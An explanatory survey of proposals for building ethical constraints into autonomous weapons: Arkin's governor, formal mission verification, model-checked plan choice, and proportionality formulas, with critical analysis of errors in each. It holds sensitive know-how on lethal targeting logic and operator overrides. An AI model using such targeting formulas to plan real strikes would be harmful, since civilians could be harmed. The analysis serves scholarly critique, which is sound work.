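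The module is partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot. Arkin and colleagues answer that people can be, if they explicitly accept responsibility at every stage, including when they write the constraints and translate them into code. The clicks would help a court find out who authorised a mission, but they don't give the operator any more control if the robot misidentifies a truck, and people often click through warnings without reading them. The feasibility test showed that the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions. It could not show how the advisor affects users' decisions, because one of the experimenters played the untrained user, and that question was left to later experiments.

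The design also lets operators override the governor. One operator can stop a strike immediately. Forcing a strike that the governor has blocked requires two people, who must acknowledge each constraint they are setting aside. The system then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the option to force a blocked strike.

The published logic for the two overrides is risky because it uses a single signal that reverses the governor's verdict, whatever it is. An operator might use the signal to stop a permitted strike. If a bus then arrives, the governor withdraws its permission, and if the signal is still on, it reverses "do not fire" into "fire". The two-person rule might prevent this, but separate controls for stopping and forcing a strike would be safer.

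A third module, the ethical adaptor, raises a number called "guilt" when a strike causes more harm than the governor predicted or an operator criticises it. As this number grows, the adaptor disables the aircraft's most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them, until humans have reviewed the mission. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot doesn't feel anything. In their example, a rotorcraft drops a bomb after the governor predicts no civilian harm, but ground forces find two civilians dead, so the adaptor raises the guilt level.

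The amount of guilt added is a × (β − θ), where β measures the harm, θ is a threshold for that robot, and a is a number from 0 to 1 that falls as the mission becomes more important. If β is 50 and θ is 10, a mission with a = 0.75 adds 30 points, while a more important one with a = 0.25 adds only 10. The same civilian deaths therefore restrict the aircraft less on a more important mission. That seems backwards if the purpose is to take a faulty weapon out of service, since the mission's importance doesn't affect whether the weapon's sensors are faulty.

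### Could a machine behave better than soldiers?

Arkin built the ethical governor to test the idea that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than human soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he gives several reasons why they might. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target. It feels no fear or anger. It may have better sensors and can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report any crimes they commit.

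Designers might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts their expectations. According to Arkin, this probably contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Much of the argument rests on how badly soldiers behave. Arkin quotes a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq:

- About 10 per cent of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily.
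- Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.
- 17 per cent thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.
- Fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

These figures are disturbing, and they make it hard to defend human judgement as a gold standard. But nobody had a matching figure for robots to compare them with. They also largely describe the conduct of troops on the ground, while an armed aircraft would more often replace a pilot, who has little opportunity to mistreat civilians in person.

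Some of the causes of civilian deaths that Arkin lists are policies, such as ethnic cleansing or the punishment of a population. A robot has no such motives, but it could be used to carry out these policies by a commander who controls its constraints. Arkin also cites a wartime study in which only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers had fired at the enemy during an engagement. Historians have disputed that figure, but if many soldiers do hesitate to kill, replacing them with robots that have a coded obligation to fire would remove that hesitation as well as the soldiers' anger.

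Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, objects to judging robots by whether they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. That standard depends on comparing total consequences, which many people reject as the basis of ethics in war. The law doesn't rely on such comparisons either, so a commander can't justify an unlawful strike by showing that other commanders order more of them.

In the group's own survey, reported in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), 66 per cent of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. This suggests that many people want more than robots that behave better than soldiers. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

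### The assumption about targets

The governor can protect civilians only if it can identify them. Arkin's group called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of the research from the start. In 2012, Arkin and colleagues conceded that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but they expected better sensors and networks to make it possible.

Sparrow thinks they underestimated the problem. To do the work of a Predator drone in Afghanistan, a robot would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, while moving and in poor light. It would also have to find and count unarmed people, including children, before it could estimate the harm from a strike. This part of the objection has weakened because image recognition has improved greatly since 2016.

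Sparrow also argues that even with a perfect camera, a robot would need to understand the local and political context to know whether an armed man or a tank was a lawful target. In some places, men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and an old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. Since the governor receives "combatant" as an input, none of its constraints can correct a mistake made by misreading this context.

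Other critics focus on the rules. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) accepts that constraints can guarantee mathematically that a system will never enter a forbidden state. But designers have to choose the rules beforehand, and a weapon will encounter situations they did not foresee. The 2009 prototype of Arkin's architecture had a definite procedure for deciding whether an act is permissible, though its most important numbers were invented. Nallur's complaint that the architecture does not specify how to decide this is therefore too harsh on the prototype.

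Dennis and Fisher criticize the governor for being reactive. It can veto a proposed action, search for another weapon or release position, and have the planner try again, but it can't propose a different kind of action, such as warning the clinic. They do value its ability to justify a decision by naming the constraint behind it, which matters after a disputed strike.

Arkin's later claims were modest. In the 2014 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin called the work "baby-steps" and said none of it was ready for the field. Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards, but called an outright ban premature. The essay defends their use only under "bounded morality", meaning in narrow missions for which designers can specify the relevant rules in advance. Arkin's examples, in a debate in Communications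 of the ACM, were room clearing, action against snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone.

Sparrow agrees that discrimination is much easier in restricted settings. A demilitarised zone with no civilians could be one. Room clearing is a strange choice of restricted setting, since a room in a town may well contain a family. Where civilians are absent and targets are easy to identify, most of the governor's prohibitions do not apply.

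### From a veto to a test score

Arkin and a colleague also adapted the architecture for health care, to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so caregivers may misread the patient's feelings. The new governor detects signs of trouble, such as a raised voice, and intervenes with a remark or a gesture. Unlike the weapons version, it proposes actions of its own.

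The military work has moved towards testing. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and two co-authors from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin describe a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They want to assess a whole weapon before commanders deploy it, whatever software it uses to make decisions. Their method divides the claim that the weapon acts ethically into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. A simulator then runs many variations of a mission and records what the weapon senses and does.

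The results feed into "autonomy readiness levels". A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it only just meets the law as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean a percentage improvement on that minimum. Letters mark additional merits, such as A for trying to reduce civilian harm beyond what the law requires.

Running many variations addresses a weakness of the 2009 demonstrations, which followed a few prepared scenes. The scoring is harder to defend, because an attack on a hospital that is not a military objective is unlawful, and it's unclear what it would mean for a weapon to be 20 per cent better than lawful. A high overall score could also hide one rare but terrible failure, as an average can when software evaluates a norm. Arkin and colleagues present the method without test results and illustrate it with the same convoy between the hospital, the apartment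 building and the taxi.

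## Mission languages and proofs made before deployment

Simulated missions can reveal faults in a weapon's software but cannot show that none remain. A proof can show this, at least within a written model of the mission. Arkin's governor checks each attack as it arises, but two other groups have tried to prove before deployment that an uncrewed vehicle will follow its ethical rules. One group, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, checks the mission orders. The other, led by the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, checks the program that chooses between plans.

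### Missions with three outcomes for every goal

The Naval Postgraduate School has worked on robot submarines since the early 1990s. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report for the arms manufacturer Raytheon, describes the first two. The designers of the first, Phoenix, assumed that replacing a submarine's captain required artificial intelligence, so they wrote a "commander" program in the logic language Prolog. It worked well at sea, but they realised that they could not, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For the next submarine, Aries, they relied on finite-state logic, in which a mission is a fixed set of steps with fixed rules for moving between them. They could then check every possible outcome and confirm that each mission did what they intended.

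Neither submarine had ethical constraints. When the group began adding them in the 2010s, it found that each step, or goal, needed a third possible outcome besides success and failure. This was a constraint warning, which means the vehicle has detected that continuing would break a rule. A goal fails only when the failure is final. If an engine doesn't start at the first attempt, the goal stays unfinished.

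In one of the group's missions, an armed uncrewed vehicle protects a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. The human commander must confirm the vehicle's identification of the boats, and must order lethal force before the vehicle uses it. A simplified version might look like this, with the numbers showing which goal comes next:

| Goal | Success | Failure | Constraint warning |
|---|---|---|---|
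| 1. Find the merchant ship and the boats | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2. Get the commander's confirmation that the boats are hostile | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3. Warn the boats off | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4. Get the commander's order to use lethal force | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5. Attack | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6. Return | End | End | End |

Goal 3 shows why constraint warnings need their own column. If the pirates ignore the warning given to them, the mission moves a step closer to an attack. If a fishing boat drifts in among them, the vehicle should withdraw instead. With only "success" and "failure" columns, the designer would have to treat the fishing boat's arrival as one or the other.

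There are 11 routes from goal 1 to goal 6. Three include an attack, and all three pass through both consultations with the commander. For a mission this small, that is a complete proof, and an officer could check it on paper.

The proof shows only that goals 2 and 4 must succeed before an attack, and the designer decides what counts as success. Brutzman and colleagues allow commanders to authorise force in real time or in advance, and mention time-outs as one way to delegate authority. If the designer set goal 4 to succeed after ten minutes of radio silence, an attack would still require goal 4 to succeed, but the commander might never have considered whether to attack these boats.

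### The command language and the ontology

Analysts draw a mission as a flow chart and then write it in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which stores the goals and branches as structured text. Conversion programs translate this text into programming languages such as Lisp and Prolog, so different robots can follow the same orders. Some of the vocabulary is still awkward; for example, the goal type for scanning the sea for ships is "SampleEnvironment".

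Another converter breaks the mission into short statements of the form subject, relation, object. The group's Mission Execution Ontology defines what such statements mean and which combinations are valid. It uses OWL, a standard language for web ontologies. The group had tried Prolog for this job too, but rejected it because some questions might be undecidable.

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, describe two relations that connect a vehicle to its mission. "canExecute" means that the vehicle can complete a particular goal. "canIdentify" means that it can recognise when it is about to violate a particular constraint. For the pirate mission, an analyst might enter:

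- Vehicle 1 canExecute "warn the boats off".
- Vehicle 1 canIdentify "bystanders in the line of fire".

According to Brutzman and colleagues, the checker can then prove that the vehicles are capable of completing their goals and that at least some runs of the mission might succeed. It can also prove that no vehicle violates a constraint in any run. This last proof depends on canIdentify. A vehicle never violates a constraint if it recognises every violation before it happens and every goal has a safe exit for that case.

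But canIdentify is just a statement that somebody enters, with no error rate and no allowance for fog or darkness. The 2022 paper explicitly assumes that a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach, and that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities.

### Trouble with OWL

OWL was designed for the web, where nobody has a complete list of facts, and two of its conventions caused problems for mission checking.

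Under OWL's open-world convention, a missing statement is unknown rather than false. Suppose the ontology requires every constraint to have a vehicle that can identify it, and the analyst forgets to assign one. An officer would want an error message, but an OWL reasoner may instead infer that some unnamed vehicle can do the job. Brutzman and colleagues found that rules meant to restrict the model sometimes added unknown entities to it in this way.

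OWL also doesn't assume that different names refer to different things. Suppose a mission must have exactly one starting goal, and the analyst enters both "search" and "attack" by mistake. Unless someone has stated that these are different goals, the reasoner can satisfy the rule by concluding that they are the same.

Programmers can add statements to rule out such inferences, but they have to remember all of them. As a remedy, the group was exploring SHACL, a web standard for checking whether data have a required form. It can report a missing entry as an error instead of assuming the entry exists somewhere.

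### What the group has tested

The group's published checks are narrower than the proofs it describes. The project's website, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, contains queries that list a mission's goals and branches, find its starting goal, and look for goals that can lead back to themselves. Because a vehicle could get stuck in such a loop, the group allows loops only with a time limit. It has left checking that a mission contains the ethical constraints it needs to future queries.

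In the hospital ship mission, an enemy plants a transmitter on a hospital ship so that it gives off the electronic signals of a warship. In one version, a swarm of robots reacts to the signals at once and attacks, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. In the other, the robots compare the signals with other evidence and need a human to confirm the identification and authorise force, so they don't attack. The group ran the same queries on both versions, but none of the queries checks for a missing confirmation. A mission can therefore have sound branches and still lead to an attack on a hospital ship.

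In December 2020, the programmer Jon Cefalu demonstrated a Python program that runs through all the variations of a mission, checks whether the mission works as intended and detects loops. Cefalu also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the language model GPT-3, and got some outlandish replies. A briefing in 2021 dealt mainly with collecting and replaying data from uncrewed vehicles. In 2020 the group listed field experiments and large-scale testing in realistic virtual environments as next steps. The Naval Postgraduate School website, whose newest entry is from March 2022, has no results from either for the armed missions.

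### Checking an agent's choice of plan

The mission checker examines orders that people wrote in advance. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wanted to verify an agent that has to choose between plans when its normal ones have failed. The agent controls an uncrewed aircraft and uses Ethan, a programming language that extends the beliefs, desires and intentions design. They assume that the aircraft operates only in civilian settings.

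When the agent runs out of plans, it asks a separate planner for new ones. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. Every concern has a rank, and a higher number means a more serious violation. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel, cannot find a safe landing site, and has these options:

| Landing site | Concerns the landing would violate |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Damage to infrastructure (4), collision with objects (3), low-flying rule (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
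| Field with people in it | Collision with people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damage to infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent compares the most serious violations first. It rejects the field with people because landing there violates a concern of rank 5. The most serious violation for each of the other two options has rank 4, and the agent chooses the road because landing there doesn't also violate a concern of rank 3. Unlike the governor, this agent may carry out a plan that violates a concern if it has no better plan.

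The group used model checking to verify the agent. In model checking, a program explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a given formula holds in all of them. Their tool runs the actual agent program on a modified Java virtual machine, so they do not need a separate model of the agent, which might contain mistakes. They still have to model the aircraft's surroundings.

In the scenario checked, another aircraft approaches head-on. The right turn required by the rules of the air has already failed, and the planner offers a left turn, an emergency landing and a return to base. In the model, the intruder can appear or disappear at any moment, and each plan can succeed or fail. There were four checks, each testing a formula for one ethical concern. Each check covered 54 states of the model and took between 21 and 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

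### The theorem, word by word

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) summarizes the earlier result as showing that the agent never executes a plan it knows is unethical unless it has no ethical plan to choose.

- **"Never"** means in no run of the model. The intruder model contains one other aircraft and three emergency plans, and its designers left open how well the method scales up. A town full of vehicles would need a far larger model.
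- **"Executes"** refers to the agent's choice of a plan. The proof doesn't cover what happens afterwards, such as whether the aircraft turns as far as it should or a missile flies straight.
- **"Knows"** means that the agent has a belief about which concerns the plan violates, and that belief comes from the planner's labels. If the planner overlooks a collision, the agent doesn't "know" about it. A later version of the work, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, is more careful and adds "to the best of its beliefs".
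- **"Unethical"** means that the plan violates a concern on a list somebody wrote for that phase of the flight. Any harm missing from the list doesn't count. The agent also ignores how many people a plan endangers.
- **"Has no ethical plan"** refers only to the plans that the planner supplied and the agent has not already tried. A harmless plan that nobody suggested makes no difference.

The last point matters especially for weapons, because this agent must always choose a plan. If a planner offered it three strikes, it would choose the least bad one and the theorem would still hold. A designer would have to make sure the options always included holding fire. Even then, the agent might reject that option if the policy ranked letting a rocket launcher escape as a serious violation.

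The four formulas are enough for the theorem as stated, because they show that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried alternative violates one too. But they don't establish that the agent picks the least unethical plan. In the fuel example, an agent that chose the field with power lines would also satisfy formulas of this kind, since landing on the road violates a concern of rank 4 as well. Dennis and colleagues say that further formulas could rule out such a choice.

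*Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) continues this line of work with a model-checking prototype in which actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

### A correct proof and a human in the hole

In another case in the 2015 paper, the proof was correct but the result was poor. The case involves a "consequence engine", a component that simulates each available action and discards those with the worst predicted outcomes, giving humans priority over the robot. The checker went through all 65,536 combinations of four actions and four bad outcomes and proved that the engine selects an action predicted to leave a human in a hole only if every other action would too.

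Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine in a simulated world, a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The engine controlled a robot, and two humans might wander towards the hole. One human never fell in. The other fell in 71.8 per cent of the time, because the robot began by moving to a far corner, which put the hole between it and that human. The engine predicted the results of only one action at a time, so it couldn't predict that this move would make a later rescue impossible. An aircraft with the same limitation might fly off to inspect a second target and then be unable to return before a bus reached the first.

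### Who checks the rule?

Both kinds of proof compare a system with rules that somebody supplied. If those rules are wrong, the proof can still succeed.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home they programmed to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. One condition of the principle is that a harmful effect must not be the means to a good one. If there was a fire at night, the home should have turned on the lights and evacuated the residents. The designers had given the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and the residents' safety a value of 10. But people need light to find their way out, so the lights were a means to the residents' safety. The principle ruled out using the lights this way because their value was negative, so the home would not evacuate anyone.

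The reasoning program had applied the principle correctly. The people involved couldn't agree on how to fix the example, although Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on. They conclude that approval by the people affected is not enough, because many of them would have missed the problem in this model. A military lawyer who approves a list of coded constraints could easily make the same mistake.

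Simple mistakes can be just as dangerous. In another scenario in Dennis and colleagues' paper, an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. It can turn left into some runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards an aircraft with people on board. The text ranks hitting that aircraft as the worst violation, but the printed program reverses the ranks. Under the paper's definition, an agent using the printed ranks would continue straight on. The agent reportedly turned left, so the reversal may be only a printing error. However, a proof that the agent follows its policy would also hold for the reversed policy.

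For this reason, Dennis and Fisher also recommend checking the rules against scenarios where people agree on the right answer. For the fuel example, they checked every combination of available landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft used the road only if no empty field was available. Checking that the home always evacuates in a fire could expose the problem with the lights. For a weapon, the designer could check that no combination of facts leads to an attack on a working hospital. Such checks are valuable, but they cover only the scenarios someone has thought of.

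### Whether the beliefs are true

Even perfect rules can lead to wrong decisions if they are applied to incorrect facts. Dennis and Fisher (2018) proposed a design that separates the ethical reasoning from the software that supplies its evidence, so that engineers can verify each part by suitable methods. This division is sensible, but a proof about the reasoning does not show that the evidence is accurate, which has to be established by other means.

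Suppose the patrol aircraft has passed both kinds of check. Its mission requires a commander to confirm every target, and its ethical policy ranks attacking a civilian vehicle as the worst violation. Holding fire is always one of its options. A charity sends a drilling truck, with long steel pipes on a tilted frame, to dig a well for the clinic. The aircraft's perception software classifies the truck as a rocket launcher.

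The planner therefore labels holding fire as a violation, because a launcher left alone might fire at a town, but it doesn't label a strike as an attack on a civilian vehicle. The commander sees the word "launcher" and a blurred picture from the same camera and confirms the target, and the aircraft destroys the truck.

Both proofs still hold. The mission went through every required goal, and the vehicle never detected a constraint violation. The agent didn't choose a plan it believed to be unethical, since it believed that holding fire was worse. A better constraint might have prevented the strike, such as one requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm the identification. But the designers would have had to anticipate this kind of error, and the second sensor could be wrong too.

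If a strike went wrong, the proofs would help investigators largely rule out the mission's branches and the choice of plan as causes, so they could concentrate on the perception software. Lawyers reviewing the weapon before deployment would need to know how often, and under what conditions, that software mistakes a truck for a launcher. They can learn that only from tests with real trucks and launchers, including some that the designers didn't choose.

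## The law of targeting written as a comparison of values

Proportionality and precautions are hard to write as simple prohibitions because both depend on comparing amounts. Arkin's governor handled this with an invented table of five levels of military necessity. Jonathan Kwik, Tomasz Zurek and Tom van Engers, researchers in the Netherlands, have proposed a more general method. In their method, software scores every possible attack for military advantage (MA) and incidental harm (IH), and the legal rules become comparisons between the scores.

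Kwik, Zurek and van Engers presented the first version in 2022, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, as a reply to critics who doubt that software could ever apply distinction or proportionality. They put every legal test that a commander applies into one system to show that a programmer could write them all down. They make no claim about whether anyone could build the parts. A real weapon might need only some of those parts. For example, a smart missile might check only proportionality, while a decision aid might only sort targets and estimate harm.

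### The targeting cycle

The model follows the targeting cycle, the routine by which commanders choose targets and match weapons to them. Militaries differ in the details, but Kwik and colleagues summarise US and NATO practice in six steps:

| Step | What happens | Legal tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal analysis | The commander works out what the operation should achieve | None yet, but the goals affect how much an attack is worth |
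| 2. Target analysis | Staff identify possible targets and the risk to civilians nearby | Distinction; the duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets |
| 3. Capability analysis | Staff compare weapons and ways of delivering them | Proportionality; minimising harm; bans on particular weapons |
| 4. Capability assignment | The commander matches weapons to targets and gives the order | Repeated checks; the duty to cancel; warnings |
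| 5. Execution | A unit carries out the order, going through a small version of the cycle itself | The same checks, until nobody can recall the weapon |
| 6. Assessment | Staff record the effects, which feed into the next round of goals | The duty to prevent and punish violations |

Kwik and colleagues concentrate on this cycle because whether a weapon is lawful depends heavily on where and how a commander uses it. A weapon that is bad at telling military from civilian objects might still be lawful underwater, where it would meet few civilians. If the area has no civilians, the commander can skip the tests that involve IH.

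In the case of the launcher near the clinic, the commander would complete the first step before take-off and the aircraft would perform much of the rest, but the commander would still be legally responsible. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) revise the model in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* and add that commanders who delegate a test must know how reliable the system is, roughly how it will behave, and how well it resists enemy countermeasures.

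### Predictions first, law afterwards

A "decision" in this model is a whole package of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery. In the 2023 version, the patrol aircraft's software would work like this:

1. It uses sensor data and intelligence to list the available decisions, such as bombing the launcher now or firing the small missile at it.
2. It removes decisions aimed directly at people or objects that the law protects.
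3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining decision and how likely each result is.
4. It scores every result for military advantage and civilian welfare.
5. It combines the scores and probabilities into expected scores.
6. It applies the legal tests, checks treaty restrictions on weapons, and removes decisions that fall short of the commander's goals.
7. It ranks the surviving decisions by military advantage. If none survives, it does not attack.

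Kwik and colleagues call the part that predicts and scores "cognitive" and the part that applies the tests "reasoning". The cognitive part can use neural networks, because battlefields are too varied for handwritten rules. The reasoning part uses explicit rules, so investigators can see which tests a decision passed or failed.

As in Dennis and Fisher's design, engineers can verify the two parts separately. They can use statistical tests for each kind of sensor and intended use, and formal proof and legal review for the rules. The model also avoids two faults of earlier designs. The software compares every option on its list, whereas Arkin's governor could accept a bomb without considering a missile. It can also reject every option, which the agent verified by Dennis and colleagues could not do because it always had to choose a plan.

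This transparency is limited, however. A log might record that an attack passed because its harm score was 4 and its advantage score was 10. After a bad strike, investigators would want to know why the harm score was only 4, and the log wouldn't show this if the score came from a neural network. Zurek and colleagues reply that human commanders also couldn't say exactly how much weight they gave to each additional officer killed or waiter injured. That is true, but a court can question a commander about what he or she knew and considered, and then judge whether the decision was reasonable.

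The 2023 article also takes the removal of unlawful targets for granted, although this is a very large step. Zurek and colleagues expect software to manage some of it soon, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, but they consider it much harder to recognise a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities.

The same framework can run on several agents. A reconnaissance drone might supply the intelligence, and another aircraft or a squad of soldiers might carry out the attack. Kwik and colleagues require the tests to take all the agents involved into account, which matters even if every aircraft runs identical software. Suppose three aircraft each calculate that destroying the launcher would bring an advantage of 10 and harm of 4. If all three fire, the advantage is still 10, because there is only one launcher, but the harm may rise to 12.

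### Three rules and three attacks

The model treats military advantage and civilian welfare as values that an attack can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. Unlike Bench-Capon and Modgil's audiences, it does not rank one value above the other. Each value can also be the total of more specific ones. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022) proposed a weighting model for comparing the two sides of the proportionality analysis. According to the 2023 article, that paper also gives a method for calculating military advantage from factors such as ground gained and disruption of enemy activity.

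Once an attack has its two scores, the main legal tests in the 2022 paper are short:

- **Choice between targets:** if MAx ≈ MAy and IHx < IHy, choose attack x.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is lawful if IH / MA ≤ p.
- **Minimisation:** choose the attack with the lowest IH / MA.

The number p marks the point at which harm becomes excessive. Suppose p is 1 and the patrol aircraft has three options, with invented scores:

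| Option | MA | IH | IH / MA | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: bomb the launcher | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Y: damage the launcher with the small missile | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Z: bomb a military supply truck beside the clinic | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | No |

No two options offer a similar advantage, so the rule on the choice between targets does not apply. X and Y are proportionate, but Z is not. X is then preferable to Y under the minimisation rule because it causes 0.4 units of harm per unit of advantage, compared with 0.5 for Y.

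But X does twice as much harm as Y, which is a strange result for a rule about minimising harm. Kwik and colleagues justify it on the ground that the legal duty to minimise harm extends only to feasible measures, and commanders may reject a safer option if it would sacrifice too much advantage. A commander could defend X this way if the missile would leave the launcher able to fire.

But the ratio is a poor guide to feasibility. Suppose the aircraft could instead drop several bombs and destroy both the launcher and a nearby ammunition store, for an advantage of 50 and harm of 19. The ratio is 0.38, so the minimisation rule ranks this attack above X even though it does nearly five times as much harm.

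Using the same ratio twice also makes the proportionality test almost redundant. If any attack is proportionate, the one with the lowest ratio is, so the test matters only when every option fails it. The ICRC's expert meeting report, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, confirms that the two duties are independent in law.

### What p means

The harm and advantage scores have no natural units, so setting p at 1 does not mean that harm and advantage must balance. If a programmer doubled every harm score, p would have to double too to keep the rule the same. Whoever sets p therefore has to know exactly how the software produces the scores.

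The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* explains that the attacker must systematically evaluate both the military advantage and the harm, and make sure that the harm is not excessive. So the law doesn't require a balance either, and a threshold is closer to what it does require. Gillard (2018), in the Chatham House study *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, also accepts that whoever makes the assessment must assign a value or weight to the harm. Gillard considers "excessive" a wide standard but not an indeterminate one, which suggests a range of defensible thresholds rather than a single correct p. Some lawyers deny that suitable numbers exist.

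The rule on similar targets also needs a threshold for how close two advantages must be. Suppose a difference of one point counts as similar, and four targets have advantages of 10, 9, 8 and 7, each with less harm than the one before. If the software applies the rule pair by pair, it ends up choosing the target worth 7, although 7 is not similar to 10. The 2023 version avoids this by requiring the two advantages to be equal, but then 10 and 9.99 do not count as similar, and the rule will almost never apply.

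Dividing by MA causes a further problem. If an attack brings no advantage, the ratio is undefined. If the attack would set back the operation, MA might be negative, which makes the ratio negative too. An attack with harm of 5 and an advantage of −2 has a ratio of −2.5, which is below any positive p, so the formula classes it as lawful. It also beats X in the minimisation test. A programmer can fix the proportionality test by writing the rule as IH ≤ p × MA, because 5 is greater than −2p for any positive p. The programmer should also exclude attacks without a positive advantage before looking for the lowest ratio.

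### When no attack survives

The software must also check the commander's goals, which the model represents as minimum scores. Suppose the commander requires an advantage of at least 5, and the aircraft has a fourth option, W, which is to wait until the launcher has fired its rockets and driven into the fields, and then destroy it there. W has an advantage of 3 and harm of 0.6, for a ratio of 0.2.

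| Option | Proportionate? | Lowest ratio? | MA of at least 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | No | Yes |
| Y | Yes | No | No |
| Z | No | No | No |
| W | Yes | Yes | No |

No option passes every test, so the aircraft holds fire. Without W, it would have chosen X, the only proportionate attack that meets the commander's requirements. W rules out X even though W itself fails those requirements.

Zurek and colleagues interpret an empty list as proof that no attack can achieve the goals within the law. This example shows that their tests don't support that conclusion, because the minimisation rule compares each option with all the others, including those that other tests exclude. A banned weapon with an excellent ratio could block every lawful attack in the same way.

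The 2023 article allows the software to run its legal tests in parallel, which saves time but causes this problem. A designer could instead first remove the options that fail the other tests, then minimise harm among the rest. In this example, that would leave X.

With this repair, harm to civilians depends heavily on the commander's goals. A minimum advantage of 5 rules out both of the less harmful attacks on the launcher, while a minimum of 3 would let the aircraft choose W. A commander could make a heavy bomb look unavoidable by setting this minimum high enough. The 2023 model also lets the commander set a minimum for civilian welfare, which could work as an absolute limit on harm. If the limit were 2, for example, the aircraft could not choose X however great the advantage.

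### A reversed inequality

The 2023 version replaces IH with Civ, the welfare of civilians, which Zurek and colleagues define as inversely proportional to IH. Their new proportionality test, using expected scores, is:

MA ≤ p × Civ

The simplest way to make Civ inversely proportional to IH is to set Civ = 1 / IH. With p = 12, the three original options give these results:

| Option | MA | Civ | 12 × Civ | Passes? |
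|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0.25 | 3 | No |
| Y | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | Yes |
| Z | 2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | Yes |

The test now rejects X, which has the best ratio of the three, and accepts Z, which has the worst. Changing p would not solve the problem. With harm held constant, increasing an attack's advantage makes it more likely to fail the test, which is the opposite of the legal rule.

The inequality is almost certainly reversed by mistake, although it appears this way in both the web and PDF versions of the article. According to the article's text, an attack is illegal when its harm is excessive compared with its advantage, and the 2022 formula has the relation in the correct direction.

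Reversing the sign would not be enough. Under MA ≥ p × Civ, an attack would become easier to justify as it harmed more civilians, because Civ would fall. The correct equivalent of the 2022 rule multiplies the two scores:

MA × Civ ≥ 1 / p

With p = 1, the products for X, Y and Z are 2.5, 2 and 0.4, so X and Y still pass and Z still fails. The 2023 article already uses the same product in its minimisation rule, which favours the attack with the highest MA × Civ.

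A lawyer who reviewed only the article's prose might approve the test, and a programmer who copied the formula would then build a quite different one. A proof that the software followed its formula would not reveal the mistake, just as a proof could not reveal the reversed ranks in Dennis and colleagues' runway example. Two simple checks would reveal it. With everything else equal, more advantage should never make a proportionate attack disproportionate, and more harm should never make a disproportionate attack proportionate.

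### How an average can hide a disaster

The software must apply all these rules before anyone knows what the attack will do. The 2023 model therefore uses expected values. It multiplies the score for each possible result by the probability of that result, then adds up the products:

Expected score = sum of (probability of the result × score for the result)

Suppose strike A would certainly cause harm of 3. Strike B has a 99 per cent chance of causing harm of 1 and a 1 per cent chance of setting off the launcher's rockets, which would hit the clinic and cause harm of 200. The expected harm from B is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.99, almost the same as from A.

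The average hides the possible disaster, as it can when software evaluates a norm. Two other features of the model can make B look much safer than A:

| | Strike A | Strike B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 3 | 2.99 |
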